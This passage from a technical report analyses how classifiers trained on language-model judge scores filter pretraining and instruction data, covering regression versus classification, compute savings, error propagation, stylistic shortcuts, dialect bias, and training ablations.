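A developer could instead treat the scores as separate categories and have the model output a probability for each. The *mmBERT-base multilingual educational-quality classifier (6-class, tartuNLP data mix)*, for example, has six outputs. The standard loss for categories depends only on the probability of the correct one, so predicting a 1 for a text that deserves a 5 is penalised no more than predicting a 4. With squared error, the penalties are 16 and 1. In regression, common scores also help the model learn rare ones, because whatever distinguishes a 4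 from a 2 probably helps to recognise a 5. The output of regression is continuous, so the developer can set the cut-off anywhere.

The drawback is that regression pulls extreme scores towards the average. In the earlier example, the ten texts to which the judge gave a 5 all received 3.2, because the classifier could not tell them from the 3s around them. The same thing happens, less visibly, wherever the classifier is unsure. If m is the average of the judge's scores and R² is the share of their variance that the classifier explains, then samples with a judge score of s receive, roughly and on average,

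m + R² × (s − m)

GigaVerbo's judge scores average 4.4. A classifier with an R² of 0.6 would give the samples that the judge scored 1 an average score of 2.4, while one with an R² of 0.9 would give them an average of 1.3.

The size of the effect varies widely among real classifiers. Pages that Hugging Face's judge scored 5 received an average of only 3.0 from its classifier, after rounding. Samples that GigaVerbo's judge scored 1 received an average of 1.3 from its classifier, which is larger and fully trained.

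The classifier's scores are pulled towards the average of its training labels, not the middle of the scale, so the effect on a filter depends on whether the cut-off is above or below that average. FineWeb-Edu's labels average 1.3 and its cut-off is 3, so the pull moves good pages below the cut-off. GigaVerbo's cut-off of 3.5 is below its average label, so the pull moves weak samples above the cut-off.

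Some of this narrowing in the range of predictions is desirable. If a judge gives a mediocre text a 5 in one call but would usually give it a 3, a prediction near 3 is better than the label. Stretching the predictions back to the full scale would also stretch the classifier's mistakes.

### Rounding and scoring the full dataset

After training, the developer runs the classifier over every sample and stores the scores. Both groups' published code clips the output to the scale and rounds it to a whole number, but also keeps the unrounded score. Hugging Face recommends keeping pages with a rounded score of at least 3, so a page with an unrounded score of 2.5 passes. This happens to offset some of the pull towards the average. Applying a cut-off of 3 to the unrounded scores would keep noticeably fewer pages.

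Rounding also discards information, because 3.6 and 4.4 both become 4. It can leave almost no data at the top of the scale. In Corrêa and colleagues' web corpus of 318 billion tokens, pages with a rounded score of 5 contain about 0.1 billion tokens, although the judge also gave very few 5s.

Even a good classifier can give misleading results if users mishandle its inputs or outputs. GigaVerbo's instruction classifier outputs numbers from 0 to 4, and users must add 1 to get scores on the 1 to 5 scale. If they forget, a cut-off of 3.5 is equivalent to 4.5 on that scale. Polygl0t also converts each conversation into a single string with a fixed template, so a user who formats conversations differently gives the model inputs unlike those it was trained on.

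The developer must also choose which version of the classifier to keep. Corrêa and colleagues saved their web classifiers every 1,000 training steps and kept the one with the best macro F1. Their 20,000 test pages included only about a dozen 5s, so a few lucky predictions on those can decide which version is chosen. Squared error over all the test pages, or accuracy at the intended cut-off, would be steadier.

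### fastText and other word-based classifiers

fastText, a program that Facebook researchers released in 2016, is much cheaper than any of these models. It gives each word a short list of numbers, averages them over the text, and applies a simple linear classifier to the average. It can do the same with short runs of words, which preserves a little word order. It runs quickly on ordinary processors, with no GPU. To train it on a judge's scores, the developer usually divides them into good and bad at the cut-off.

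Averaging limits what fastText can detect. It can learn that advertisements use certain words and textbooks use others. It can't compare a response with its instruction, because both go into the same average. One wrong date among 60 words also hardly changes the result. fastText is therefore a reasonable choice for scoring web pages, but a poor one for scoring how well a response follows its instruction.

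In *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025) trained three fastText classifiers for Arabic web text. They used curated sources such as Wikipedia as good examples and raw web text as bad ones, then tested the classifiers on 100 human-labelled pages. Half of the pages came from the plain text that the web archive Common Crawl supplies, and half from a more careful extraction tool.

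One classifier was right on 94% of the first 50 pages but had an F1 of zero. The published figures imply that only three of those pages were good and that this classifier rejected all 50. Another found all three good pages but also accepted 22 of the 47 bad ones, so its accuracy was 56%. On the other 50 pages, where good text was much more common, the second classifier had an accuracy of 92% and an F1 of 0.92. These figures are imprecise because there were so few pages, but they show how much a classifier's apparent quality can depend on how the developer extracted the text.

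### Small language models as classifiers

A regression output gives one score, but a developer who wants many can train a small language model to write them all, as Idahl and colleagues did for 18 properties. They had several large models annotate documents in 57 languages, using a rubric of about 8,000 words. They then trained versions of Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the results. Training each version took a few hours on four H100s. Safety filters stopped the large models from annotating some problematic documents, so the team labelled a small number by hand.

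Training lets the small models work without most of the rubric. The large models needed about 14,000 tokens of instructions for every document, while the trained ones need about 800. For a 1,000-token document, this cuts the input from 15,000 tokens to 1,800, although caching the instructions between calls can avoid some of the repeated processing. General-purpose models did worse with the short instructions than with the long ones, so the saving depends on the training.

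The smallest model agreed with Gemini 3 Pro nearly as well as the largest, which has 4 billion parameters. Averaged over 17 of the properties, their agreement scores were 0.73 and 0.78. This type of classifier takes more compute to run than a model of the same size with a regression output, because it writes about 145 tokens per document, but a single call produces values for every property. Corrêa and colleagues' best classifiers for educational value and toxicity use different base models, so scoring their corpus on both requires two passes.

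Some developers use a small judge that someone else has already trained instead of training their own. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) turned web documents into more than a billion instruction-answer pairs. They trained their own small models to write the pairs but filtered them with Flow Judge, a ready-made judge with 3.8 billion parameters. It scored each pair from 1 (an irrelevant answer) to 5 (an answer that addresses the question without vague or repetitive material), and they kept pairs scoring 4 or more. In practice, this filter also removed pairs with badly filled-in templates or answers that the source document did not support.

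A ready-made judge needs no labelled samples for training, and the developer can change the rubric without retraining it. But the developer cannot choose whose grades it learned from, and has no test set of large-judge scores to compare it with unless they make one. Like a large judge, it still requires a few hundred human labels.

### Does it help to write a reason?

Corrêa and colleagues trained two versions of their instruction classifier from Qwen3-4B. The regression version reached a macro F1 of 0.80 after two passes through the data. The other version, which writes out a score and a short reason, reached 0.72 despite a third pass.

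The weaker result has several possible causes. The second version copied the judge's format, with the score before the reason. It also trained on both the score and every word of the reason, and those words far outnumber the single digit the filter uses. Finally, when a model predicts digits as text, 1 and 4 count as equally wrong if the answer is 5.

Writing an assessment of a text before rating it can help small models match human ratings. In *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (Ghari, Peters and colleagues, 2026), a large model assessed each text on several criteria. One small model learned to write such assessments, and another learned to predict human ratings after reading them. On summaries, the second model's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.46 with human ratings, compared with 0.25 for a model of the same size that rated directly and 0.44 for the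 large model. Rewarding the first small model for assessments that led to accurate ratings raised the correlation to 0.48.

Explanations alone did not help on a second task, which was rating how far people had succeeded in getting harmful instructions out of an AI assistant. The correlation was 0.66 with explanations and 0.67 without, and rose to 0.71 only after the extra reward stage. Ghari and colleagues also trained on human ratings rather than a judge's scores, so their method needs labels that most data filters lack. The model also has to write an explanation for every sample, which would cancel much of the saving that made a classifier attractive.

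### How many labels are enough

AlOtaibi and colleagues also trained a classifier for educational value, this time on judge scores. Qwen2.5-72B graded 100,000 Arabic pages from 0 to 5, and the team fine-tuned BGE-M3, a multilingual embedding model, on those scores, with some allowance for rare ones. The classifier's macro F1 was 0.48, close to the 0.50 that Hugging Face reached with 450,000 labels. AlOtaibi and colleagues conclude that the method works with far fewer examples.

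| Classifier | Base model | Adjusted in training | Labels | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Snowflake-arctic-embed | New output only | 450,000 | 0.50 |
| Arabic web pages | BGE-M3 | Fine-tuned | 100,000 | 0.48 |
| Portuguese web pages | BERTimbau-large | New output only | 680,000 | 0.57 |
| GigaVerbo instructions | Qwen3-4B | All but the embedding layer | about 500,000 | 0.80 |

The comparison is suggestive at best, because the two projects also differ in language, judge, base model and how much of the model they trained. Macro F1 is also sensitive to rare scores, because it weights every score equally. Hugging Face's 0.50 includes an F1 of 0.02 for pages with a score of 5, and the test set had only 125 of them. The average for the other five scores is 0.59. A classifier that did slightly better on those 125 pages could match 0.50 while doing worse on the other 99.7%. GigaVerbo's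 0.80 does not mean that its classifier is better than the others, because its task and mix of scores were different.

The number of labels on the rarer side of the cut-off matters more than the total. In FineWeb-Edu, 9% of the test pages scored 3 or more, so 100,000 labels would include about 9,300 pages worth keeping. In GigaVerbo, the bad samples are rarer. The judge gave 13% of the test samples a 3 or less, so about 65,000 of the 500,000 labels would be for bad samples.

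A developer can test whether more labels would help by training the classifier separately on a quarter, half and all of the existing labels. If the error on held-out samples is no lower with all the labels than with half, further grading is unlikely to be worth the cost. If the error is still falling, the trend gives a rough estimate of how much doubling the labels would reduce it.

### Using one classifier for several languages

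A multilingual embedding model places texts with the same meaning close together, even when they are in different languages, so a classifier trained in one language may work in another. Turki and colleagues tested this with a small network on top of frozen embeddings from XLM-RoBERTa, a model that covers about 100 languages. They trained one version on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and used it to rank French web pages. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with the ranking from a classifier trained on French. For a version trained on six Romance languages, including French, the correlation was 0.89.

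When Turki and colleagues left French out of the Romance group, the correlation fell to 0.71. They suggest that closely related languages may interfere with one another. But this version also used a larger and different set of good examples, so leaving out French may not have caused the drop.

A model trained on French text chosen by the Nordic classifier was also slightly better than one trained on the French classifier's choice, but the difference was smaller than the variation between random seeds, so it is safer to call the two equal. Pooling many languages gave better results than a single-language classifier in Chinese, Spanish and Arabic, and slightly worse results in French.

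These classifiers learned to separate curated text from random web pages. Much of the curated text came from question-and-answer collections and Wikipedia, and Turki and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers may recognise formatting that is the same in every language. There is also some evidence that classifiers trained on judge scores work in new languages. JQL-AI, which published the classifiers that Ali and colleagues trained for European languages, says those classifiers work in languages outside their training data, as long as the embedding model covers those languages.

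All of this concerns web pages. A classifier for instruction adherence would have to understand an instruction in the new language well enough to notice a missed requirement, which is harder than recognising an encyclopaedic style. The labels can also change with the rubric's language. AlOtaibi and colleagues' judge scored the same 10,000 Arabic pages lower when the rubric was in Arabic than when it was in English.

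### What the classifier saves

The saving depends on the size of the collection and on how much smaller the classifier is than the judge. For GigaVerbo-v2 SFT, a rough estimate can start from the speeds that Idahl and colleagues published. On A100s, their model with 4 billion parameters took 27 GPU-hours per million documents. The estimate assumes that:

- GigaVerbo's classifier, which is the same size, runs at the same speed.
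- The judge, with 32 billion parameters, takes eight times as long, or 216 GPU-hours per million.
- Training on a sample takes three times as much computation as scoring it.
- The collection has 4.1 million samples, its size after filtering.

| Step | A100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Judge grades 500,000 samples | 108 |
| Classifier trains on them twice | 81 |
| Classifier scores 4.1 million samples | 111 |
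| **Total with a classifier** | **300** |
| **Judge grades all 4.1 million** | **886** |

The classifier cuts the compute needed to about a third. The saving may be larger, because GigaVerbo's classifier processes no instructions and generates no text, while Idahl and colleagues' model does both. It may be smaller if the judge is less than eight times slower. On the same hardware, Idahl and colleagues' largest model took only about twice as long as their smallest, which has less than a sixth of the parameters.

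The same assumptions give a break-even point. If J and C are the costs of judging and classifying one sample, n is the number of labelled samples and e is the number of passes in training, a classifier pays for itself once the collection is larger than

N = n × (J + 3eC) / (J − C)

With 500,000 labels and two passes, the break-even point is one million samples. Below that, having the judge grade everything is cheaper. With 100,000 labels, the break-even point falls to 200,000 samples.

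For very large collections, labelling and training take up little of the total computing time, so the saving approaches the ratio of the two models' speeds. A classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 10,000 GPU-hours to score the 372 million documents of the Portuguese web corpus, while the judge would need about 80,000. The much smaller encoders that Corrêa and colleagues used would need even less. By the earlier estimate for FineWeb, Hugging Face's classifier needed about 1/250 of the computing time that its judge would have needed.

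A trained classifier is also reusable. Scoring another 4.1 million samples of the same kind would take 111 GPU-hours, with no new labels or training. If the new samples came from a different model or covered different tasks, the developer would first need to check that the classifier still predicted the judge's scores, by having the judge grade a few thousand of them.

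## How errors pass from judge to classifier to kept data

A filter's classifier inherits the judge's errors and adds its own, and developers usually publish only the errors it adds. Some model cards include a confusion matrix, a table that counts test samples by the judge's score and the classifier's rounded score. Readers can use these counts to calculate how the classifier behaves at any whole or half-point cut-off that rounding preserves. The figures below for the GigaVerbo and FineWeb-Edu filters were calculated this way unless the text attributes them to a developer. They all measure agreement with the judge, not with people.

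### The GigaVerbo instruction filter

The judge gave a score of 3 or more to 9,478 (94.8%) of the 10,000 test samples on Polygl0t's model card. Corrêa and colleagues report an F1 of 0.98 at this threshold, but a filter that kept every sample would have an F1 of 0.97. Calculated from the confusion matrix, the classifier's F1 is 0.99 for kept samples and 0.82 for rejected samples. It passes 113 of the 522 samples that the judge scored below 3.

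The reported 0.98 matches the average of the two classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size. It matters which F1 a developer reports. For the version of the classifier that also writes a reason, Corrêa and colleagues report 0.88 at the same threshold. If that were the F1 for kept samples on a similar test set, this version would score lower than keeping every sample.

The group's actual cut-off was 3.5, which separates rounded scores of 3 and 4. For the Instruct models it used 4.5 on most tasks. These are the numbers of test samples that pass each cut-off:

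| Judge's score | Test samples | Pass at 3.5 | Pass at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 | 3 (2%) | 2 (1%) |
| 2 | 327 | 15 (5%) | 4 (1%) |
| 3 | 790 | 150 (19%) | 7 (1%) |
| 4 | 2,524 | 2,424 (96%) | 348 (14%) |
| 5 | 6,164 | 6,159 (99.9%) | 5,860 (95%) |

At a threshold of 3.5, the classifier keeps 168 of the 1,312 samples that the judge scored 3 or lower (13%), most of which scored 3. It removes 105 of the 8,688 that the judge scored 4 or 5. About 1.9% of the kept samples are therefore ones the judge would have removed. Cohen's kappa between the classifier's decisions and the judge's is 0.88, so the classifier copies the judge well.

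The summary on Polygl0t's card lists an accuracy of 0.894 and a macro F1 of 0.81, while the card's matrix gives 0.887 and 0.80. These differences are too small to affect the conclusions here.

A larger discrepancy arises if the test samples represent the finished dataset. In the matrix, 71% of the samples that pass at 3.5 also pass at 4.5. Retrieval samples make up 48% of the finished dataset, so even if every other sample passed at 4.5, about 800,000 retrieval samples would also have to pass to reach 71%. The average retrieval sample has 512 tokens, but the training mixture for the Instruct models contains only 2.2 million retrieval tokens, which is fewer than three for each of those 800,000 samples.

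The test samples and the finished dataset must therefore differ in their mix of tasks or scores, unless the group selected the retrieval samples by some further rule. If the test set contained few retrieval samples, the error rates above are weak evidence about almost half of the dataset. A confusion matrix for each task would show whether those rates hold for retrieval samples.

### The FineWeb-Edu filter

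Hugging Face reports an F1 of 82% for its classifier at a cut-off of 3. In the published confusion matrix of 46,867 web pages, F1 is 0.68 for kept pages and 0.97 for rejected pages. The average of the two is 0.827, so the reported figure is probably a macro average. This is a legitimate measure, but a reader could easily mistake it for the share of pages in FineWeb-Edu that the judge would score 3 or higher.

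The classifier's precision, calculated from the confusion matrix, is 76%. It keeps 3,513 pages, of which the judge scored 2,679 at 3 or more. It removes another 1,660 pages that the judge would have kept, so its recall is 62%. Most of the errors are on pages the judge scored close to the cutoff. The judge gave a 2 to 92% of the wrongly kept pages and a 3 to 93% of the wrongly removed ones.

The classifier gives a rounded score of 5 to only one of the 125 pages that the judge scored 5. This does little harm at a cut-off of 3, where 107 of the 125 pass, but it matters more at stricter cut-offs. Corrêa and colleagues, for example, used FineWeb-Edu pages with a score of 4 or more as part of the English data in the second stage of pretraining one model. At that cut-off, the classifier keeps only a third of the pages that the judge scored 4 or 5. Hugging Face warns that at higher scores the classifier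 might "overfit to academic looking content".

Polygl0t's classifier for educational value in Portuguese has the same weakness at the top of the scale, where it recognises one of twelve 5s. The table compares the three classifiers at the cut-offs that matter for their use:

| Classifier and cut-off | Judge would keep | Precision | Recall | F1, kept samples | F1 if everything is kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
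| GigaVerbo instructions, 3 | 94.8% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| GigaVerbo instructions, 3.5 | 86.9% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Portuguese web pages, 3 | 25.9% | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| Portuguese web pages, 4 | 6.3% | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 3 | 9.3% | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 4 | 2.0% | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.04 |

FineWeb-Edu's 0.68 is lower than GigaVerbo's 0.99, but it improves much more on the result of keeping everything. Picking out the best 9% of a web crawl is also harder than removing the worst 5% of a mostly good dataset.

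### Combining the two sets of errors

Suppose a judge rejects 60% of the truly bad samples, as in the earlier example, and a classifier copies 78% of the judge's rejections, as GigaVerbo's does at a cut-off of 3. The combined filter then catches about 0.60 × 0.78, or 47%, of the bad samples. The full formula adds the bad samples that the judge accepted but the classifier happens to reject:

share of bad samples caught = S × r + (1 − S) × f

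Here S is the judge's specificity, r is the share of the judge's rejections that the classifier also rejects, and f is the share of the judge's acceptances that the classifier rejects. In the GigaVerbo matrix f is only 0.7%, so the second term hardly changes the result. Nobody has published the GigaVerbo judge's specificity against human labels, so this example uses an invented value of 60% for S. If 27% of the samples in a dataset are bad, the share of bad samples among those kept rises from about 14% with the judge alone to about 17% with the classifier.

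The formula assumes that, for a given decision by the judge, the classifier's decision doesn't depend on whether the sample is really good or bad. That is unlikely to be exactly true. In the earlier example of 1,000 samples, the judge rejected 164 bad samples and 36 good ones. The classifier would copy about 157 of these 200 rejections and add about five of its own. If all the rejections it failed to copy were of bad samples, it would catch only 44% of the bad samples. If it accepted all 36 good samples that the judge rejected, and its five additions were all bad, it would catch 59%.

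The copying rate also varies by kind of sample. At a cut-off of 3, GigaVerbo's classifier copies 96% of the rejections where the judge gave a 1, but only 68% of those where it gave a 2. The judge gives a 1 to gibberish and answers in the wrong language, and a 2 to answers that miss the main point of the question. Answers that miss the point are therefore more likely to be kept, and a developer who put the average of 78% into the formula would underestimate how many of them remain.

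When a filter keeps only a small part of a corpus, the same multiplication applies to the good samples. If a judge recognised 80% of the useful web pages and a classifier, like Hugging Face's, accepted 62% of the pages the judge accepted, the filter would keep about half of the useful pages.

### When the classifier corrects the judge

Multiplying the two rates gives too pessimistic an estimate when the judge's errors are random, because a regression classifier learns the average score for similar texts.

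Suppose 1,000 samples look alike to the classifier and all deserve a 3. The judge's scores vary by chance, so it gives 700 of them a 3 and 300 a 4. The classifier learns to predict the average, 3.3, and rejects all 1,000 at a cut-off of 3.5, while the judge would have kept 300. The classifier is more accurate than the judge here, but a confusion matrix that treats the judge's scores as correct would count 300 errors by the classifier.

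Averaging only helps if the average stays on the right side of the cut-off despite the judge's errors. If the judge gave 600 of these samples a 4, the average would be 3.6 and the classifier would keep all 1,000, including the 400 that the judge scored correctly. Errors that depend on the text don't cancel either. When a judge overrates answers with bullet points, bullet points predict higher scores, and the classifier learns to overrate those answers too.

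There is some evidence that classifiers correct judges' errors in practice. JQL's classifiers agreed slightly better with human labels than their judges did, though error correction was not the only reason. Hugging Face attributes most of its classifier's mismatches to noise in the judge's scores. The matrix can't confirm this because it has only one judge score per page.

A developer could have the judge regrade the samples on which it and the classifier disagreed, perhaps ten times each. If the judge's average score for a sample falls on the classifier's side of the cut-off, noise in the original score explains the disagreement. The GigaVerbo test set has 273 such samples at a cut-off of 3.5, so regrading them would take 2,730 calls. People would still need to read some of the samples on which the judge and classifier agree, to find errors that both make.

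### Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia

The FineWeb-Edu classifier rejects 38% of the pages that its judge would keep. Rejecting these pages at random would shrink the corpus but otherwise change it little. But if the classifier relies on a shortcut, a feature that often accompanies quality but isn't quality itself, the filter will favour some kinds of page over others.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested one possible shortcut in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (May 2026). They had Qwen2.5-72B rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia articles, telling it to change only how the information was presented. They then scored both versions with Hugging Face's classifier and two from Nvidia's NemoCurator collection, one trained on scores from a Mixtral judge and the other on scores from a Nemotron judge.

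| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Newly admitted at a cut-off of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, while the results section gives 6%. Either figure is large for this filter, which keeps only 7.5% of pages in Hugging Face's own test set. Admitting another 6% would enlarge the filtered corpus by about four-fifths. Someone could deliberately use the same trick to get propaganda or spam into training data.

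Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also sorted FineWeb documents into 26 subject areas and tested 20,000 from each with Hugging Face's classifier. Average scores rose in every area, so the effect isn't limited to subjects that Wikipedia covers well.

Some of this rise may reflect real improvement. Rewriting a cluttered web page as an encyclopaedia article can make it clearer, and the FineWeb-Edu rubric gives a point for clear writing. The rewriting model may also have added or corrected information despite its instructions. People would have to grade both versions of the same page to distinguish real improvement from scoring error.

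Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three master's students each score the same 100 documents by Hugging Face's criteria. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of the judge, Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers conclude that many of the classifiers' problems come from the judge. The JQL comparison fits this conclusion, since people there were also stricter than Hugging Face's judge. But the researchers had chosen documents whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

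A generous judge also doesn't explain why style changes the classifier's score. A direct test would be to have the judge score both versions. If its scores rose as much as the classifier's, the classifier would be reproducing the judge's response to the rewriting. If they rose less, the classifier would have exaggerated that response or learned a separate shortcut. All three classifiers use the same embedding model, Snowflake-arctic-embed, so they could share a shortcut that comes from the embeddings.

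An equivalent test for the GigaVerbo filter would change whether a response follows its instruction and keep the style the same. The model card demonstrates the classifier on two answers to a question about the capital of Portugal, one naming Lisbon and the other giving the assistant's favourite colour. Almost any classifier could tell these apart. A more informative test would change 1822 to 1889 in a correct answer about Brazil's independence, or pair a polished response with a slightly different instruction, and measure how far the score falls.

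### Small differences and strict cut-offs

A slight preference for one kind of text can greatly change what a filter keeps. Suppose the scores of two groups of pages follow bell curves with averages of 1.5 and 1.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.9. This 0.3-point gap equals the effect of Wikipedia style on the FineWeb-Edu classifier's scores.

| Cut-off | Kept from the higher-scoring group | Kept from the lower-scoring group | Ratio |
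|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 59% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 4.8% | 2.3% | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.27% | 0.09% | 2.9 |

The preference is the same in each row, but its effect grows because a stricter cut-off keeps only the far end of each curve. A developer who finds a gap of 0.3 between average scores could therefore badly underestimate the change in the corpus.

### Topics that grow and shrink

Some change in the mix of topics is intended, since a filter for educational value should keep more science than celebrity gossip. A change is more suspicious when one filter raises a topic's share of the data and another with the same stated aim lowers it.

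Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025), in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, found such a case. They had Gemma-3-12B grade the educational value of more than a million Romanian web pages on the FineWeb-Edu scale and label each page's topic, format and reading level. They then trained one small classifier to predict the grade and the three labels, ran it on the Romanian part of a large web corpus, and kept the pages with a predicted grade of at least 3.5. Because the classifier also predicts topics, they could compare the mix of topics before and after filtering, and compare it with the mix in English data.

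Food and dining made up a similar share of the Romanian and English corpora before filtering. The Romanian filter increased that share and the English filter reduced it. After filtering, the Romanian corpus also had a much smaller share of science, mathematics and technology than the English one, and a larger share of finance and business.

The comparison can't show which filter scored food pages more accurately. Romanian recipe sites may contain more explanation than English ones. The two languages also had different judges, educational-value classifiers and topic classifiers, any of which could produce part of the difference. But the FineWeb-Edu scale doesn't select the same subjects in every language.

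Negoiță and colleagues chose their judge using 100 human-labelled texts, about four for each of their 24 topics if spread evenly. That is far too few to detect that a judge scores recipes too high and physics too low. Once a classifier can predict topics, labelling the whole corpus takes little compute, and a developer can use those labels to decide which topics need more human labels. If people agree that the kept recipes are good, the developer may still want to limit their number, but that is a decision about the mix of training data rather than a correction to the scores.

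Applying a classifier to a language outside its training data can also change how much text it keeps. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (October 2026) reports that score values shift in languages the classifier was not trained on. A fixed cut-off would then be stricter in one language than another, even if the classifier ranked the pages in each language equally well. Keeping a fixed share of each language avoids this problem, as long as the languages have similar shares of good pages. The study also found that classifiers derived from English ones performed on par with multilingual baselines, without an English-centred bias, which suggests that English labels don't always impose English preferences.

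### Whose writing the filters remove

Quality filters can also favour some writers over others. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) applied a reconstruction of GPT-3's quality filter to articles from US high school newspapers. The filter tended to score articles higher if they came from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not match other reasonable measures of quality, such as the factual reliability of news articles. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, cite the study as an example of how developers' values enter a model through their definition of quality.

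Lucy and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, compared filters on web pages where site owners describe themselves, using the owners' stated occupations and locations. Some quality filters selected largely by topic, favouring certain occupations, and some language filters discarded English pages from some parts of the world more often than from others.

GPT-3's developers trained its filter on examples of text they considered good, such as Wikipedia and books, without using a language-model judge. A judge with a written rubric might avoid the bias toward text that resembles those examples, because it scores text on its usefulness for teaching. It might also bring the bias back, since the judge was trained on text that other filters had selected.

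In a newer study, *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested sixteen filters, including some based on judges. They used web documents that a dialect classifier had labelled as African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and an equal number labelled as White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the African American Language documents.

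The published list of filters reaches sixteen only if the four criteria of QuRating, the method that learned from pairwise choices, count separately. Six of the sixteen then rely on a language model's judgments: the four QuRating filters, FineWeb-Edu's classifier, and AskLLM, which prompts a language model directly. Two of the three exceptions were trained on Wikipedia text without a judge, so at least five of the six judge-based filters must have been among the thirteen. The paper's text does not give a separate figure for FineWeb-Edu's classifier.

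The finished corpora show the same pattern. Deas and colleagues found African American Language in about 0.03% of a sample of FineWeb documents and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, roughly a thirty-fold fall. Some of that fall is unrelated to dialect, because song lyrics and social media posts are seldom educational in any variety of English. Most of the sixteen filters scored transcripts of natural speech in African American Language above lyrics and tweets, so the kind of text affects the scores too.

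The counts are also rough. The dialect classifier was trained on tweets, and when native speakers checked its labels on another web corpus, C4, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents it had flagged. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The difference between the two groups may therefore partly reflect a bias against lists rather than against the dialect.

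Researchers could isolate the effect of dialect by having native speakers write the same explanation in both varieties and comparing the scores, much as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz compared two styles. If the judge scores both versions equally and the classifier doesn't, the developer can add labeled examples of the lower-scoring variety to the classifier's training data. If the judge also scores one version lower, the developer would have to change the rubric or the judge first, because more labels from the same judge would only train the classifier to reproduce the judge's preference more accurately.

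## Whether filtered data trains better models

The most direct test of a filter is to train models on the data it keeps. Using the same settings, a developer trains copies of one starting model on different selections of data, then compares them on tests not used in the filtering. The selections should include the filtered data, the unfiltered data, and a random sample of the unfiltered data the same size as the filtered set.

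For web text, one model can often serve as both the unfiltered control and the size-matched random control. A test model is trained on only a fraction of a web corpus, so a random sample of the unfiltered corpus is already the right size. Instruction datasets are small enough to use whole, so training on the full dataset can give different results from training on a random subset the size of the filtered set.

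### What each control rules out

The comparison with a random sample is needed because a small dataset can train a model as well as a large one, however the samples are chosen. In the DS² experiment by Pang and colleagues, training on 10,000 random samples worked almost as well as training on the full 300,000. A filter that picked 10,000 samples and matched the full dataset would therefore be little better than random selection. Selection by judge scores did beat random selection in that experiment, though some of the gain may have come from the method's preference for unusual samples.

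| Filtered data beats | What the win leaves open |
|---|---|
| The text the filter rejected | Whether filtering is better than using everything |
| The full dataset | Whether any smaller dataset would have done as well |
| A random sample of equal size | Whether the filter chose better samples or just a different mix of tasks |
| A random sample with the same size and mix | Whether the win would survive other tests and repeated runs |
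| Another developer's dataset | Which of many differences caused the win |

The mix of tasks matters for GigaVerbo because the 4.5 cut-off removed nearly all the retrieval samples. A model trained on the filtered data would differ from one trained on a random sample mainly in how much retrieval data it was trained on. Drawing the random sample task by task, in the same proportions as the filtered data, would remove that difference.

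Models trained on the same data with different random seeds get different scores, so repeated runs matter. Several of the experiments below included only one training run per dataset.

### Kept text against rejected text

To test their web corpus, Corrêa and colleagues trained four 1.5-billion-parameter models on 46 billion tokens each. The first was trained only on pages that the classifier had scored 3 or higher for educational value, the second only on pages scored below 3, the third on synthetic text, and the fourth on equal parts educational and synthetic text. On five Portuguese benchmarks, scaled so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 100, the first model averaged 39.31 and the second 28.05. On ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the first answered 32.8% correctly and the second 25.6%, which is about what guessing would give.

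The classifier clearly separates more useful pages from less useful ones, at least for these benchmarks. But none of the models was trained on an unfiltered sample of the corpus, which is what a developer without a filter would use. Educational text makes up 37% of the corpus's tokens. If results rose in proportion to its share of the training data, an unfiltered model would average about 32, and the filter's gain would be 7 points instead of 11. The relationship may not be proportional, so the true gain could be smaller or larger. Training a fifth model on unfiltered text would have measured it directly, adding about a quarter to the 1,600 kWh that the four models used.

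Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Device*, ran a similar experiment in German and did include a model trained without the classifier filter. They were building ELMOD, a 2.7-billion-parameter model that can run on a phone. They used a Mistral judge to score 1.4 million web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and trained a classifier to predict those scores. They then trained six models on 20 billion tokens each.

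| Training text | Words left in one web crawl | Result on German tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pages that simple rules had removed | – | Worst |
| Pages that passed the rules, no classifier | 100% | Clearly better |
| Classifier score 1 or higher | 48% | No further gain |
| Classifier score 2 or higher | 17% | Better again |
| Classifier score 3 or higher | 4% | No further gain |
| Pages scoring 1.5 to 2, rewritten by Qwen3-8B | – | Level with cut-offs 2 and 3 |

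The model in the first row was trained on text that the rules rejected, such as very short pages and pages with too few ordinary German words. Its results show how bad rejected text can be, but they are a test of the rules rather than the judge. The model still kept improving as it trained on this text.

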